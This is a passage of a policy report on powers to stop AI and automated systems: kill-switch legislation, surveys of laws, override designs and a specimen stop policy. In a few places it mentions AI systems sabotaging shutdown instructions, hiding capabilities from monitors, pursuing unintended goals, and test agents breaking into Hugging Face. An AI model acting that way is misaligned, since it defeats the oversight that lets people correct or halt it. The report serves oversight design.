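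The rule sensibly puts the burden on agencies, because an agency that has done no testing must stop using the tool even if nobody has proved that it does harm. But the rule would not necessarily stop a tool that met every requirement and still made many mistakes. Each agency judges its own compliance, and its chief AI officer may waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase the overall risk or hinder critical operations. The failure of Australia's checks on its job-seeker penalties gives some reason to doubt that agencies will judge themselves well.

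Private companies face no comparable federal rule. California and, from January 2027, New York require developers of the most advanced models to report serious safety incidents, within 24 hours if someone may be about to die or suffer serious injury. Perez notes that neither state gives the office that receives the report any power to interrupt the model.

California's legislature has also considered a hold on individual cases. Under a 2026 bill, the PAUSE Act, if a user showed credible signs of crisis twice within 72 hours, a companion chatbot would have had to stop replying to that user until a human moderator had read the exchange. The bill did not become law. The hold would have needed careful design, because someone in distress might have been left without a reply until a moderator was free.

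### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would create a federal power to stop AI systems, which current law lacks. It would cover AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, if the company sells access to them and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a single account or pattern of use, and shut the system down.

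The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate, and could follow only once a "covered incident" had occurred:

- someone or something had sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system had done something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million of damage;
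- the system had hidden a capability, an intention or an action from its monitors;
- the system had pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Incidents during safety tests would not count. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, tell users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The government would then check that it had. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

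The sponsors, a Democrat and a Republican, say in a press release that the bill addresses two problems from the summer of 2026, the attack on Hugging Face and the awkward use of export law against Fable 5 (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). The bill seems to cover less than they promise. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a cybersecurity test, so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion for testing applied, although the government could answer that a test ends when the agents leave the test environment. With Fable 5, the government knew of a way around the safeguards, but as far as anyone has disclosed, no incident on the list had taken place. So the Secretary would have had no power to act.

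The triggers also vary widely in strictness. One requires ten deaths or $100 million of damage, while another would be met if a model hid a single action from its monitor, even if no harm followed. The proportionality requirement should prevent a shutdown over something trivial, but the company would have to guess what the Secretary will consider proportionate.

Under the bill, a company would have 15 days to report an incident, so the Secretary might learn of it too late for an order to help. The maximum penalty for disobeying an order is $20 million a day, which equals the daily revenue of a company that takes in $7.3 billion a year. A larger company might lose less by paying the penalty than by shutting down its main product, unless the government also went to court, which the bill allows.

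The U.S. Congress record shows that the bill was introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917. It then went to a subcommittee on cybersecurity, and according to Perez it had not become law by early October. It will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### Seven of forty

Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI, and found a binding requirement to stop something, or to be able to, in only seven. The EU's AI Act is one of them. The others are:

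| Law | Who may or must stop what | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | Companies must repair, suspend or recall a system, and state agencies may require this | A serious incident |
| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency may require an emergency shutdown | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies |
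| South Korea, Framework Act on AI | The science minister may order a company to end a violation | An investigation has found a breach of safety duties |
| China, rules on generative AI (2023) | Regulators may suspend a service | The provider refuses to correct a violation, or the case is serious |
| China, rules on human-like AI (2026) | The provider must limit or stop its service, and regulators may order it to | A major security threat, or refusal to make corrections |
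| California, AI Transparency Act | The provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours | The customer has removed the system's ability to label its output |

Only the EU's Act, Vietnam's law and the older Korean law provide a way to stop a system in operation. None of the seven sets out who may authorise a restart and on what evidence. The older Korean law gives dozens of officials a broad emergency power but does not specify who should act first. The newer one gives a single minister a power that is too slow for an emergency.

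Thirteen of the forty are laws on companion chatbots in twelve American states, and none of them provides for a stop. Counting those thirteen as one would raise the fraction to seven out of 28, or a quarter. Perez also leaves out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as the one that let California suspend Cruise's permits, and data protection law, which Italy used against ChatGPT. The survey therefore shows that laws written specifically for AI rarely provide for stopping it, but it does not show that governments lack the power to stop it.

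### A right to override a city's software

Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, proposes a stopping power for the software that runs a city's electricity distribution, public buildings and traffic lights. It has three levels:

| Who orders the stop | Longest duration | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer on duty | 4 hours | An immediate risk to safety or to the system |
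| A designated city official | 72 hours | A measure of fairness, accessibility or service has passed its limit |
| A standing civic board that includes community representatives | 30 days | The effects are material, persistent or systemic |

Any resident may ask for an override, but only the official or the board can grant one at the upper two levels. Each stop switches the system to a fallback that engineers have tested. Traffic lights, for example, go back to a fixed timetable in which pedestrians get a turn in every cycle.

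The design requires more care for longer stops. An engineer can act on a suspicion because a mistaken stop lasts four hours at most, but a board that orders a month-long stop must examine the evidence and demand a repair plan. This seems a better way to handle false alarms than a single high threshold.

The numerical triggers include a disparity ratio, which is the harm to a protected group as a share of what the group would normally receive, divided by the same share for everyone else. If customers who depend on medical equipment lose 12% of the electricity they need during a shortage and other customers lose 10%, the ratio is 1.2, the limit Mushkani uses for illustration.

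Mushkani tested the idea in three computer simulations with invented data. In the electricity simulation, the ordinary controller cut supply by 76.5 megawatt-hours over a day, and 65% of the cut fell on protected customers, who accounted for about a quarter of demand. Relative to their demand, protected customers lost 5.61 times as much as others. The override left the total cut unchanged but lowered that ratio to 0.69. In the simulation of a community centre used by older people, the override prevented two hours of uncomfortable cold and used about 1% more energy.

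In the traffic simulation, pedestrians waited 48 seconds less on average and vehicles lost six seconds. With one person per vehicle, this saves time overall if there is more than one pedestrian for every eight vehicles.

The fallbacks treated people more fairly than the ordinary controllers did in these simulations, but this doesn't show that an override is the right way to introduce them. A city that can share out power cuts more fairly without cutting more electricity in total should do so every day. Nobody in the simulations had to gather evidence, persuade an official or convene a board, so the time limits and the division of authority remain untested. Mushkani describes the results as estimates of relative effects, not forecasts for any city.

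The paper also offers a mathematical guarantee that doesn't always hold. It states that if a fallback keeps the disparity ratio below the limit at every moment, the ratio over the whole period will stay below it too. Suppose that in the first hour protected customers and everyone else each need 30 megawatt-hours, and the operator cuts both groups by half. In the second hour the protected customers need 10 and everyone else needs 90, and there are no cuts. The two groups lose equal shares of their demand in each hour. But over the two hours the protected customers lose 15 of 40 megawatt-hours, or 37.5%, and the others lose 15 of 120, or 12.5%, so the ratio is 3. The guarantee holds if both groups' demand rises and falls together. Otherwise the city also has to check the ratio over the whole period, because a fallback that meets the limit every hour may still breach it overall.

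The 30-day maximum would have been too short for several of the stops in earlier sections. Even if an engineer, an official and a board acted one after another, the stop would last just over 33 days, whereas the Boeing 737 MAX needed 20 months of repairs and tests. Mushkani doesn't explain what happens if the software is still faulty when the stop expires. A board could reasonably renew a hold if it had to look at new evidence each time.

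### A duty to keep AI agents stoppable

Perez's own proposal concerns AI agents, which are hard to stop because several companies run parts of them. He lists six places where someone could interrupt one:

1. the model that generates the agent's instructions;
2. the connections to the tools and services it uses;
3. the server that runs the agent's program;
4. the servers that run the model;
5. the processors underneath;
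6. the power supply.

Stopping one part of an agent system may leave the others working. If the model's owner cuts off the model, the agent's program can still carry out instructions it has already received. If the deployer blocks one tool, the program may try another. Interrupting the system also cannot recall an e-mail that the agent has already sent.

He therefore wants a law requiring whoever controls each place to remain able to stop the agent there, under a joint plan drawn up before anyone uses the agent. A public agency could order companies, including cloud companies, to interrupt the agent to prevent serious and imminent harm. Each order would have to identify the activity to be stopped, give reasons and state the conditions for resuming. It would expire after a short time unless the agency showed a fresh need. The companies could have the order reviewed promptly. Outside evaluators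 would have an enforceable right to see the developer's evidence.

Such a plan would have been useful in the Salesloft Drift theft, where several companies and their customers could each take only some of the steps needed to stop it. A voluntary group faced the same difficulty with Conficker, a computer worm that began to spread in 2008. Perez quotes a participant as saying that the group could not force anyone to do anything, "because they'd quit".

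He supports the duty with his study of AI incidents, in which two language models from different companies classified 1,213 cases of harm. Nobody stopped the system in 972 of them, although in 340 of those someone could have. The other 632 lacked either the legal authority to stop it (506 cases) or a technical means (126). For AI agents, the lack of a technical means was the more common gap, found in 30 of 35 cases.

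The evidence for the general point is fairly good, though Perez counted every deepfake and similar fabrication as a case of missing authority, which raises the figure of 506. The evidence about agents is much thinner. Of the 30 agents that nobody had the means to stop, 15 were vehicles, eight were robots and only six were the kind of software agent his list of six places is designed for. The argument for the duty rests mainly on how such agents work and on a few serious incidents, such as the one at Hugging Face.

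A network of stop controls would also create risks. Someone could shut down a hospital's software by forging an official command, so Perez wants every command authenticated. He discusses processors that would work only while a manufacturer or regulator kept renewing their permission. These would fail safely if an agent escaped, but a fault in the renewal system could disable everyone's computers at once, much as a fault in one checking system disrupted Google's cloud services worldwide.

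Because some stops will fail, Perez also proposes protections that don't depend on them. The law could require a delay before hard-to-undo actions become final, so that a large transfer would wait before settlement and a deleted file would remain recoverable. This case-level hold needs no trigger. Delaying a deletion causes few problems, but delaying an emergency payment could be harmful, and he would limit the hold to actions whose possible harm justifies the wait. Hospitals, banks and utilities would also have to be able to provide a minimum service without AI, which would make a suspension easier to order because it would harm fewer people.

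### The drilling moratorium

The aftermath of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster provides the best argument against giving officials broad power to stop systems. After the oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, the US Department of the Interior banned deepwater drilling for six months. A federal court blocked the ban, calling it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters" and objecting that the department had treated every deepwater rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that failed.

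The department withdrew the order and issued a second one with much the same effect. The trial court held it in contempt, but an appeals court reversed the contempt finding in 2013 because the injunction had forbidden only the first order. According to a study that Perez cites, the Gulf coast lost about 60,000 jobs and deepwater permits fell by about 71%. Rigs left for other regions, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. It is hard to tell how much of this the moratorium caused, since the spill itself would have made companies and regulators more cautious.

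The court's objection applies less to copies of the same software than to oil rigs. Rigs differ in their equipment and crews, but every Boeing 737 MAX had the same version of MCAS. Regulators didn't need to examine each aircraft before grounding them all. Similarly, an agency that finds a dangerous fault in one copy of an AI model has good reason to suspect every other copy. It has much less reason to suspect a different company's model, so an order to suspend all models above a certain size would be open to the court's objection. The agency would need evidence that the models shared a cause of the fault, such as a common training method or a flaw in a tool they all used.

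The episode also shows that a court may offer little protection against a hasty stop, since the drilling companies won their case and still could not drill. A company would be worse off in one respect under the AI Kill Switch Act, which sets no time limit on an order, whereas the moratorium was due to end after six months. Perez's proposal is better on this point because an order would lapse unless the agency justified it again. However, an agency determined to keep a system switched off could presumably renew the order, much as the Interior Department reissued its ban.

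## What the cases share, where they differ, and how to write the triggers

The table shows who could stop what in each of the main cases, on what evidence, and what happened next. A dash marks information missing from the published accounts.

| Case | Who could hold one decision | Who could suspend the process | Trigger for the suspension | Written beforehand? | Fallback | Restart conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
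| Pauses in US shares | Brokers' automatic limits | The exchanges | A price stuck at the edge of its band for 15 seconds | Yes, as a number | Investors wait | An auction finds a price |
| Knight Capital | Automatic limits on orders | Its own staff | None | No | – | – |
| US drug trials | The participant's doctor | The sponsor or the FDA | A statistical boundary, or a risk the FDA finds unreasonable | The boundary as a number, the FDA's ground in words | Check-ups continue | After an FDA hold, the sponsor satisfies the agency |
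| Michigan's sepsis alerts | Clinicians, by disregarding an alert | The hospital's clinical AI committee | Nurses' complaints | No | Clinicians' own judgement | – |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Pilots | National regulators | A second crash | No | Other aircraft | New software, separated wires, pilot training |
| Cruise taxis | The car's software | California's DMV | A crash and a dispute over video of it | Not as a number | – | Cruise never regained its driverless permits |
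| Google's example error-budget policy | – | The service's team | More errors in four weeks than the target allows | Yes, as a number | The current version keeps running | Errors back within the target |
| Robodebt | The tribunal | The government | A lawsuit and the Solicitor-General's opinion | No | – | The government ended the practice |
| Job-seeker penalties | An official who accepted an excuse | The department's Secretary | Legal doubts | No | Payments continue | The Secretary finds the process lawful |
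| Meta's image banks | Reviewers, on appeal | The teams running the banks | An alert for many successful appeals | Yes, but the number is secret | – | – |
| OpenAI's tests, July 2026 | – | OpenAI | An alert about credentials | No | – | OpenAI decided run by run |
| OpenAI's Astra, August 2026 | – | OpenAI | Evaluators could not rule out "Critical" ability | Yes, in words | Work continues under stricter security | Stricter security in place |
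| ChatGPT in Italy | – | The data protection authority | Suspected breaches of privacy law | In law, not as a number | – | Five published conditions |

Numerical triggers appear where somebody was already counting something closely tied to the harm, such as prices, failed requests or successful appeals. Drug trials produce evidence slowly but can still use a number because they have a comparison group. Somebody had to interpret the evidence when it was a crash, a legal opinion or a nurse's complaint. Fast measurement makes a numerical trigger possible but doesn't guarantee one. Knight Capital had no rule for comparing the orders entering and leaving its router, and Meta's alert didn't get anyone to act in time.

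In most rows that name both roles, the person who could stop one decision could not suspend the whole system. A pilot could switch off MCAS on one aircraft, and a tribunal member could cancel one debt. These people often see the errors first, so a stop policy has to give them a way to reach whoever can suspend the system.

In the 737 MAX and ChatGPT rows, outsiders judged whether the repair was good enough, as the FDA does after a clinical hold. The Australian department and OpenAI judged their own repairs.

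### How often anyone stops an AI system

Most of these cases are well documented because they became scandals or enforcement actions, so they can't show how often people stop a harmful system. Perez's study of AI incidents gives a rough idea. Nothing interrupted the system in 972 of its 1,213 cases, or about 80%. Perez took 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, and Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex each classified them independently. The count excludes 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part.

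The study defines a stop strictly. In 2016 a security robot knocked into a small child in a Californian shopping mall and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but the study counts this as no stop because the harm was already complete. The 241 incidents with a stop break down as follows:

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| The company withdrew or paused it | 76 | 32% |
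| A government agency ordered it | 58 | 24% |
| A court ordered it | 41 | 17% |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 | 14% |
| A built-in technical control stopped it | 32 | 13% |

The categories are rough. Robodebt counts as a court-ordered stop, although the government had given up income averaging eight days before the court ruled. The small share of technical controls may also understate their usefulness. A control that works in time often leaves no harm to report, so its successes are likely to be missing from the database.

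Of the 632 cases in which a stop was possible but absent, 506 lacked the authority for it. For physical harm, as for AI agents, the technology was more often missing:

| Kind of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |

The "physical" cases include chatbots as well as robots and cars. In 18 of the 51 physical cases without the technology, the system was a chatbot or something similar, and the harm was mostly self-harm or resulted from medical advice.

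The count of 506 cases of missing authority depends heavily on the rule that put deepfakes and similar fabrications in that category. Perez reports that both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases. Without those cases, missing authority would still outnumber missing technology by 257 to 126. But nobody can reliably screen out such material in advance, so a reader could reasonably class the 249 cases as missing technology, which would then be the more common gap by 375 to 257. These counts are rough, because Perez identified the 249 cases by searching the models' explanations for key phrases. His own check reclassifies only the 78 cases in which the rule settled a disagreement between the models, and leaves the share for authority at 68% or more.

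The finding that most systems kept running without being stopped is more robust. Among the 677 incidents that both models classified identically throughout, 83% had no stop, close to the overall result. The models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, and on whether a stop had been possible in 60%. Corrected for chance, those figures fall to 0.46 and 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement also does not guarantee accuracy. Perez re-examined 24 difficult cases on which the models agreed and changed the classifications of five.

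All of this describes reported incidents, most of them recent and publicly visible. The database probably underrepresents back-office failures that get little public attention, like the job-seeker penalties.

In 340 incidents, someone could have stopped the system but did not, compared with 241 in which someone or something did stop it. The 340 is uncertain, because the models' answers often differed on what counted as an available stop and Perez's rules put many of the doubtful cases in this group. Still, it suggests that the means and authority to stop a system are often not enough, and that people also need to know when to act.

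### A specimen stop policy

Suppose a benefits agency runs an automated earnings check. Each working day, the software compares the earnings recipients report with their employers' payroll records and reduces payments to those who seem to have earned more than they reported. It has five rules, including one for unreported overtime and one for unreported jobs. Each rule makes about 80 reductions a day, or 400 a week, and about 40 of those 400 lead to an appeal. Engineers can switch off each rule separately. A reduction takes effect when the agency sends its payment file to the bank at 5 p.m.

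The payments director runs the check and answers for the savings it makes. A head of decision quality reports to the agency's chief executive and not to the payments director. The agency writes these triggers:

| Stop | Trigger | Who or what stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | A field that the rule needs is blank or contains a default value | The software |
| Hold | The recipient disputes a fact behind the reduction | Any caseworker |
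| Hold | The reduction would take more than a quarter of the payment, or the recipient faces eviction | The software for the amount, any caseworker for eviction |
| Suspension | A court, a tribunal or the agency's lawyers conclude that a rule is unlawful | The head of decision quality, on the same day |
| Suspension | Ten or more appeals against one rule succeed in a week | The software |
| Suspension | One rule makes 120 reductions in a day, or the number of payroll records changes by a fifth overnight | The software |
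| Suspension | The previous day's monitoring report is missing | The software, which refuses to start |

The other clauses are:

1. The head of decision quality may suspend any rule or the whole check on other grounds too. A duty officer from the same team is the deputy, is on call at all hours, and has the same power. The payments director may suspend a rule but may not restart it. If a caseworker is away, the team leader handles that person's holds.
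2. A hold lasts at most 20 working days. If the agency has not settled the matter by then, it drops the reduction and must start again with new evidence. The head must confirm, narrow or end a suspension in writing within two working days, and review it every 20 working days. A suspension never ends just because time has run out.
3. During either stop, recipients keep their previous payment. Staff process by hand any change that would raise a payment.
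4. Within five working days of a suspension for a fault, the agency works out when the fault began and who has lost money since, including people who never appealed. It repays them without a claim if its records show the loss, and writes to the others.
5. After a false alarm, the duty officer may restart the rule on the same day, once she has recorded the harmless cause. After a real fault, the repaired rule must correctly decide every case it is known to have got wrong. It must then decide 300 new cases without repeating the fault, as judged by caseworkers who have not seen its answers. A lawyer compares it with the statute, and a reviewer from the ombudsman's office must agree to the restart. In its first week the rule handles a tenth of the cases.
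6. Twice a year, once at night, the duty officer switches off a live rule without warning the staff. The agency records how long it takes for the reductions to stop.

The legal trigger needs an addition, because both Australian schemes kept running while legal advice was still in draft. If a lawyer doubts in writing that a rule is lawful, even in a draft, the head has five working days to suspend the rule or record why not.

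The limit of 120 reductions is 50% more than on a normal day. If the daily number varied only by chance, it would reach the limit on about one day in 50,000. The number also jumps after holidays and at the end of the tax year, so the agency should test the limit on past data first. A hospital would be unwise to switch off a sepsis model whenever its inputs changed, but the benefits agency can respond more strictly because its fallback is to keep paying people for a few more days.

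The restart test uses 300 cases because, if the rule still repeated the fault in 1% of cases, the chance of seeing none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A sample that size could easily miss a fault that affects one person in 1,000, so the rule must also correctly decide the cases it previously got wrong.

Practice seems to matter as much as the written powers. After the death on the Somerville escalator, the transit authority ran a campaign telling riders to use the emergency buttons. Perez reports that when the same escalator trapped a second rider in July 2026, someone used the emergency stop within about two minutes. The campaign may not fully explain the quick response, because the first death was also widely reported.

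An agency that buys its software also needs these powers in the contract. Nextgov's *The government is buying AI faster than it is assigning authority*, a commentary by the attorney Arthur Sidney, points out that contracts determine whether an agency gets usable logs, notice of changes and the right to intervene. Without those terms, the duty officer might have to ask the supplier to switch off a rule, then wait for an answer.

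### One fault, hour by hour

A company that runs payrolls for many employers updates its software, and the payroll file now lists employees' year-to-date earnings in the field for monthly earnings. Nothing looks wrong at first, because the field is filled in and the file has the usual number of records.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 07:00 | The check starts. |
| 07:10 | The overtime rule makes its 120th reduction. The software switches the rule off and pages the duty officer. |
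| 07:40 | She can find no harmless cause, so she leaves the rule off and holds all 120 reductions. |
| 09:15 | Three people call to dispute reductions from the previous week. A caseworker restores their payments, notices that their employers use the same payroll company, and tells the duty officer. |
| 10:30 | Analysts find the error in the file. It explains 97 of the 120 reductions. |
| 11:00 | The duty officer learns that the rule for unreported jobs reads the same field. That rule made 95 reductions, too few to trigger a stop. She suspends it and holds those reductions too. |
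| 14:00 | A search of older files shows that a few employers received the update a week earlier. The overtime rule wrongly reduced 60 payments that week. |
| 16:00 | The agency repays the 60 people. |
| 17:00 | The payment file goes to the bank without any of the day's reductions under the two rules. |

If nothing had stopped it, the overtime rule would have made about 420 reductions that morning, 340 of them wrong. The volume trigger stopped it early, and the delay until 5 p.m. gave staff time to withdraw the reductions it had already made.

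The same trigger did not go off in the first week, when the error added only about 12 reductions a day to the usual 80. About six of the 60 people affected would have appealed. Their appeals, added to the usual four successful ones, might just have set off the reversal trigger, but only once they were decided, perhaps three months later.

Suppose both rules stay off for ten working days while the payroll company corrects its software and the agency runs the restart test. That delays about 1,600 reductions by an average of a week. If a correct reduction is worth £15 a week, the agency overpays by about £24,000 at most. But it avoids wrongly cutting hundreds of payments on the first day alone.

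### Automatic triggers or judgement

The software detected the problem with the overtime rule, but a person had to notice that another rule had the same problem. People disagree about how much to leave to each.

People who have discretion over whether to act often don't act, even after they have seen the problem. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that bank supervisors had identified numerous concerns at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank as early as 2018. The supervisors issued no enforcement actions, which would have required the banks to deal with the problems, and both banks failed in March 2023. GAO recommended that the Federal Reserve adopt measurable criteria for moving from a concern to enforcement, and still listed that recommendation as open in August 2026. According to GAO, the other supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, planned to require its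 examiners to escalate concerns in certain situations, rather than only consider doing so.

But the regulators' existing automatic triggers did not help. They are based on a bank's capital, roughly the cushion that absorbs its losses. GAO found that both banks had strong capital measures in 2022, because capital tends to lag behind other signs of trouble, such as a shortage of ready cash. An automatic trigger responds only to what it measures. GAO proposed further triggers for interest rate risk, concentrated assets and poor management, though somebody would still have to judge whether management was poor. Congress had not acted on the proposal by February 2026.

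Airlines have the opposite arrangement, in which the trigger is written down but a person must act on it. If an approach is unstable, for instance because the aircraft is coming in too fast, the pilots should perform a go-around, which means breaking off the landing and climbing away. Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) reports that about 4% of approaches are unstable and that only about 3% of those end in a go-around. In a million approaches, about 40,000 should therefore end in a go-around, but only about 1,200 of those do.

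Accidents are rare, so nearly all of the other 38,800 landings must end safely, and pilots may have learned from experience that the trigger is usually a false alarm. The figures therefore don't necessarily show that pilots can't be trusted with the choice. Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* warns that a go-around is itself "not without risk", and that the industry must understand this risk before it encourages more of them. An automatic go-around on every unstable approach might therefore cause accidents as well as prevent them. AIN (2017) reports that the foundation's Greg Marshall wanted managers to be engaged and policies to be realistic. A narrower rule that pilots follow would probably do more good than a broad one they ignore. According to Perez, the industry has responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore, which leaves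 the decision with the crew.

Staff can also work around a numerical trigger. A reviewer who knows that the tenth successful appeal will stop the rule may hesitate to allow it, or delay it until the following week. Random audits by a separate team make this harder.

Whether software or a person decides to stop should depend mainly on the consequences of a mistaken stop. At the benefits agency, a mistaken stop costs a few days of possible overpayment, so the software can stop first and a person can decide whether to restart. The duty officer then has to give a reason for continuing, whereas a bank supervisor could let the system keep running by doing nothing. At a refinery or in a cockpit, where stopping is dangerous, a trained person should be able to decline the stop but should have to record why, and someone should later check whether the refusals were justified.

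### Should the person who can stop the system run it?

In MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Real Question to Ask About AI Governance*, Adobe's head of AI and data governance argues that most large companies give the power to stop an AI system to the wrong people. Ethics officers and governance councils can raise concerns, but the decision usually rests with someone whose main job is to ship products and meet revenue targets. At Adobe, every AI system has a named owner, and the central steering committee reports to the trust and security organisation instead of the product team. The principle is that people who can block a system should not report to those who benefit from its approval. The article doesn't describe the committee ever stopping anything, so its argument rests more on incentives than on results.

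Public agencies have incentives of this kind too. Officials who have promised savings have a reason to keep a programme running even when, as with the British tax authority's checks on child benefit claims, none of the money saved would go to them.

But the people who operate a system usually understand it best. An independent officer may take hours to grasp what an engineer sees at once, and may not know what else a stop will break. She also has a bias toward stopping, because the public will blame her if a harmful system keeps running but will rarely notice the benefits lost when she stops a sound one.

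The break-even condition compares the uncorrected error rate with D/H, the loss from a delay divided by the harm from an error. It shows how both biases arise. An officer who bears none of the loss from a delay will treat D as zero, so any error will seem to justify a stop. If a manager never meets the people the system wrongs, he or she will treat H as close to zero, and no error rate will seem high enough. Having both of them take part in setting the trigger beforehand limits the damage either can do later.

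It is safer to let either the operator or the independent person stop the system, but only the independent person restart it, as the specimen policy does. The operator can then act on what she knows in an emergency but can't approve her own repair. Nextgov sensibly adds that anyone authorized to halt a system should not have to get through complicated legal, procurement and technical reviews first.

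The failed banks show that independence is not enough. Their supervisors worked for public bodies and had no share in the banks' profits, yet they took no enforcement action. Supervisors can also grow close to the people they supervise, so GAO suggests rotating the case managers of large banks. It notes that another regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, documents disagreements between examiners and their superiors. The benefits agency could likewise rotate its duty officers and record every suspension request that the head of decision quality refuses.
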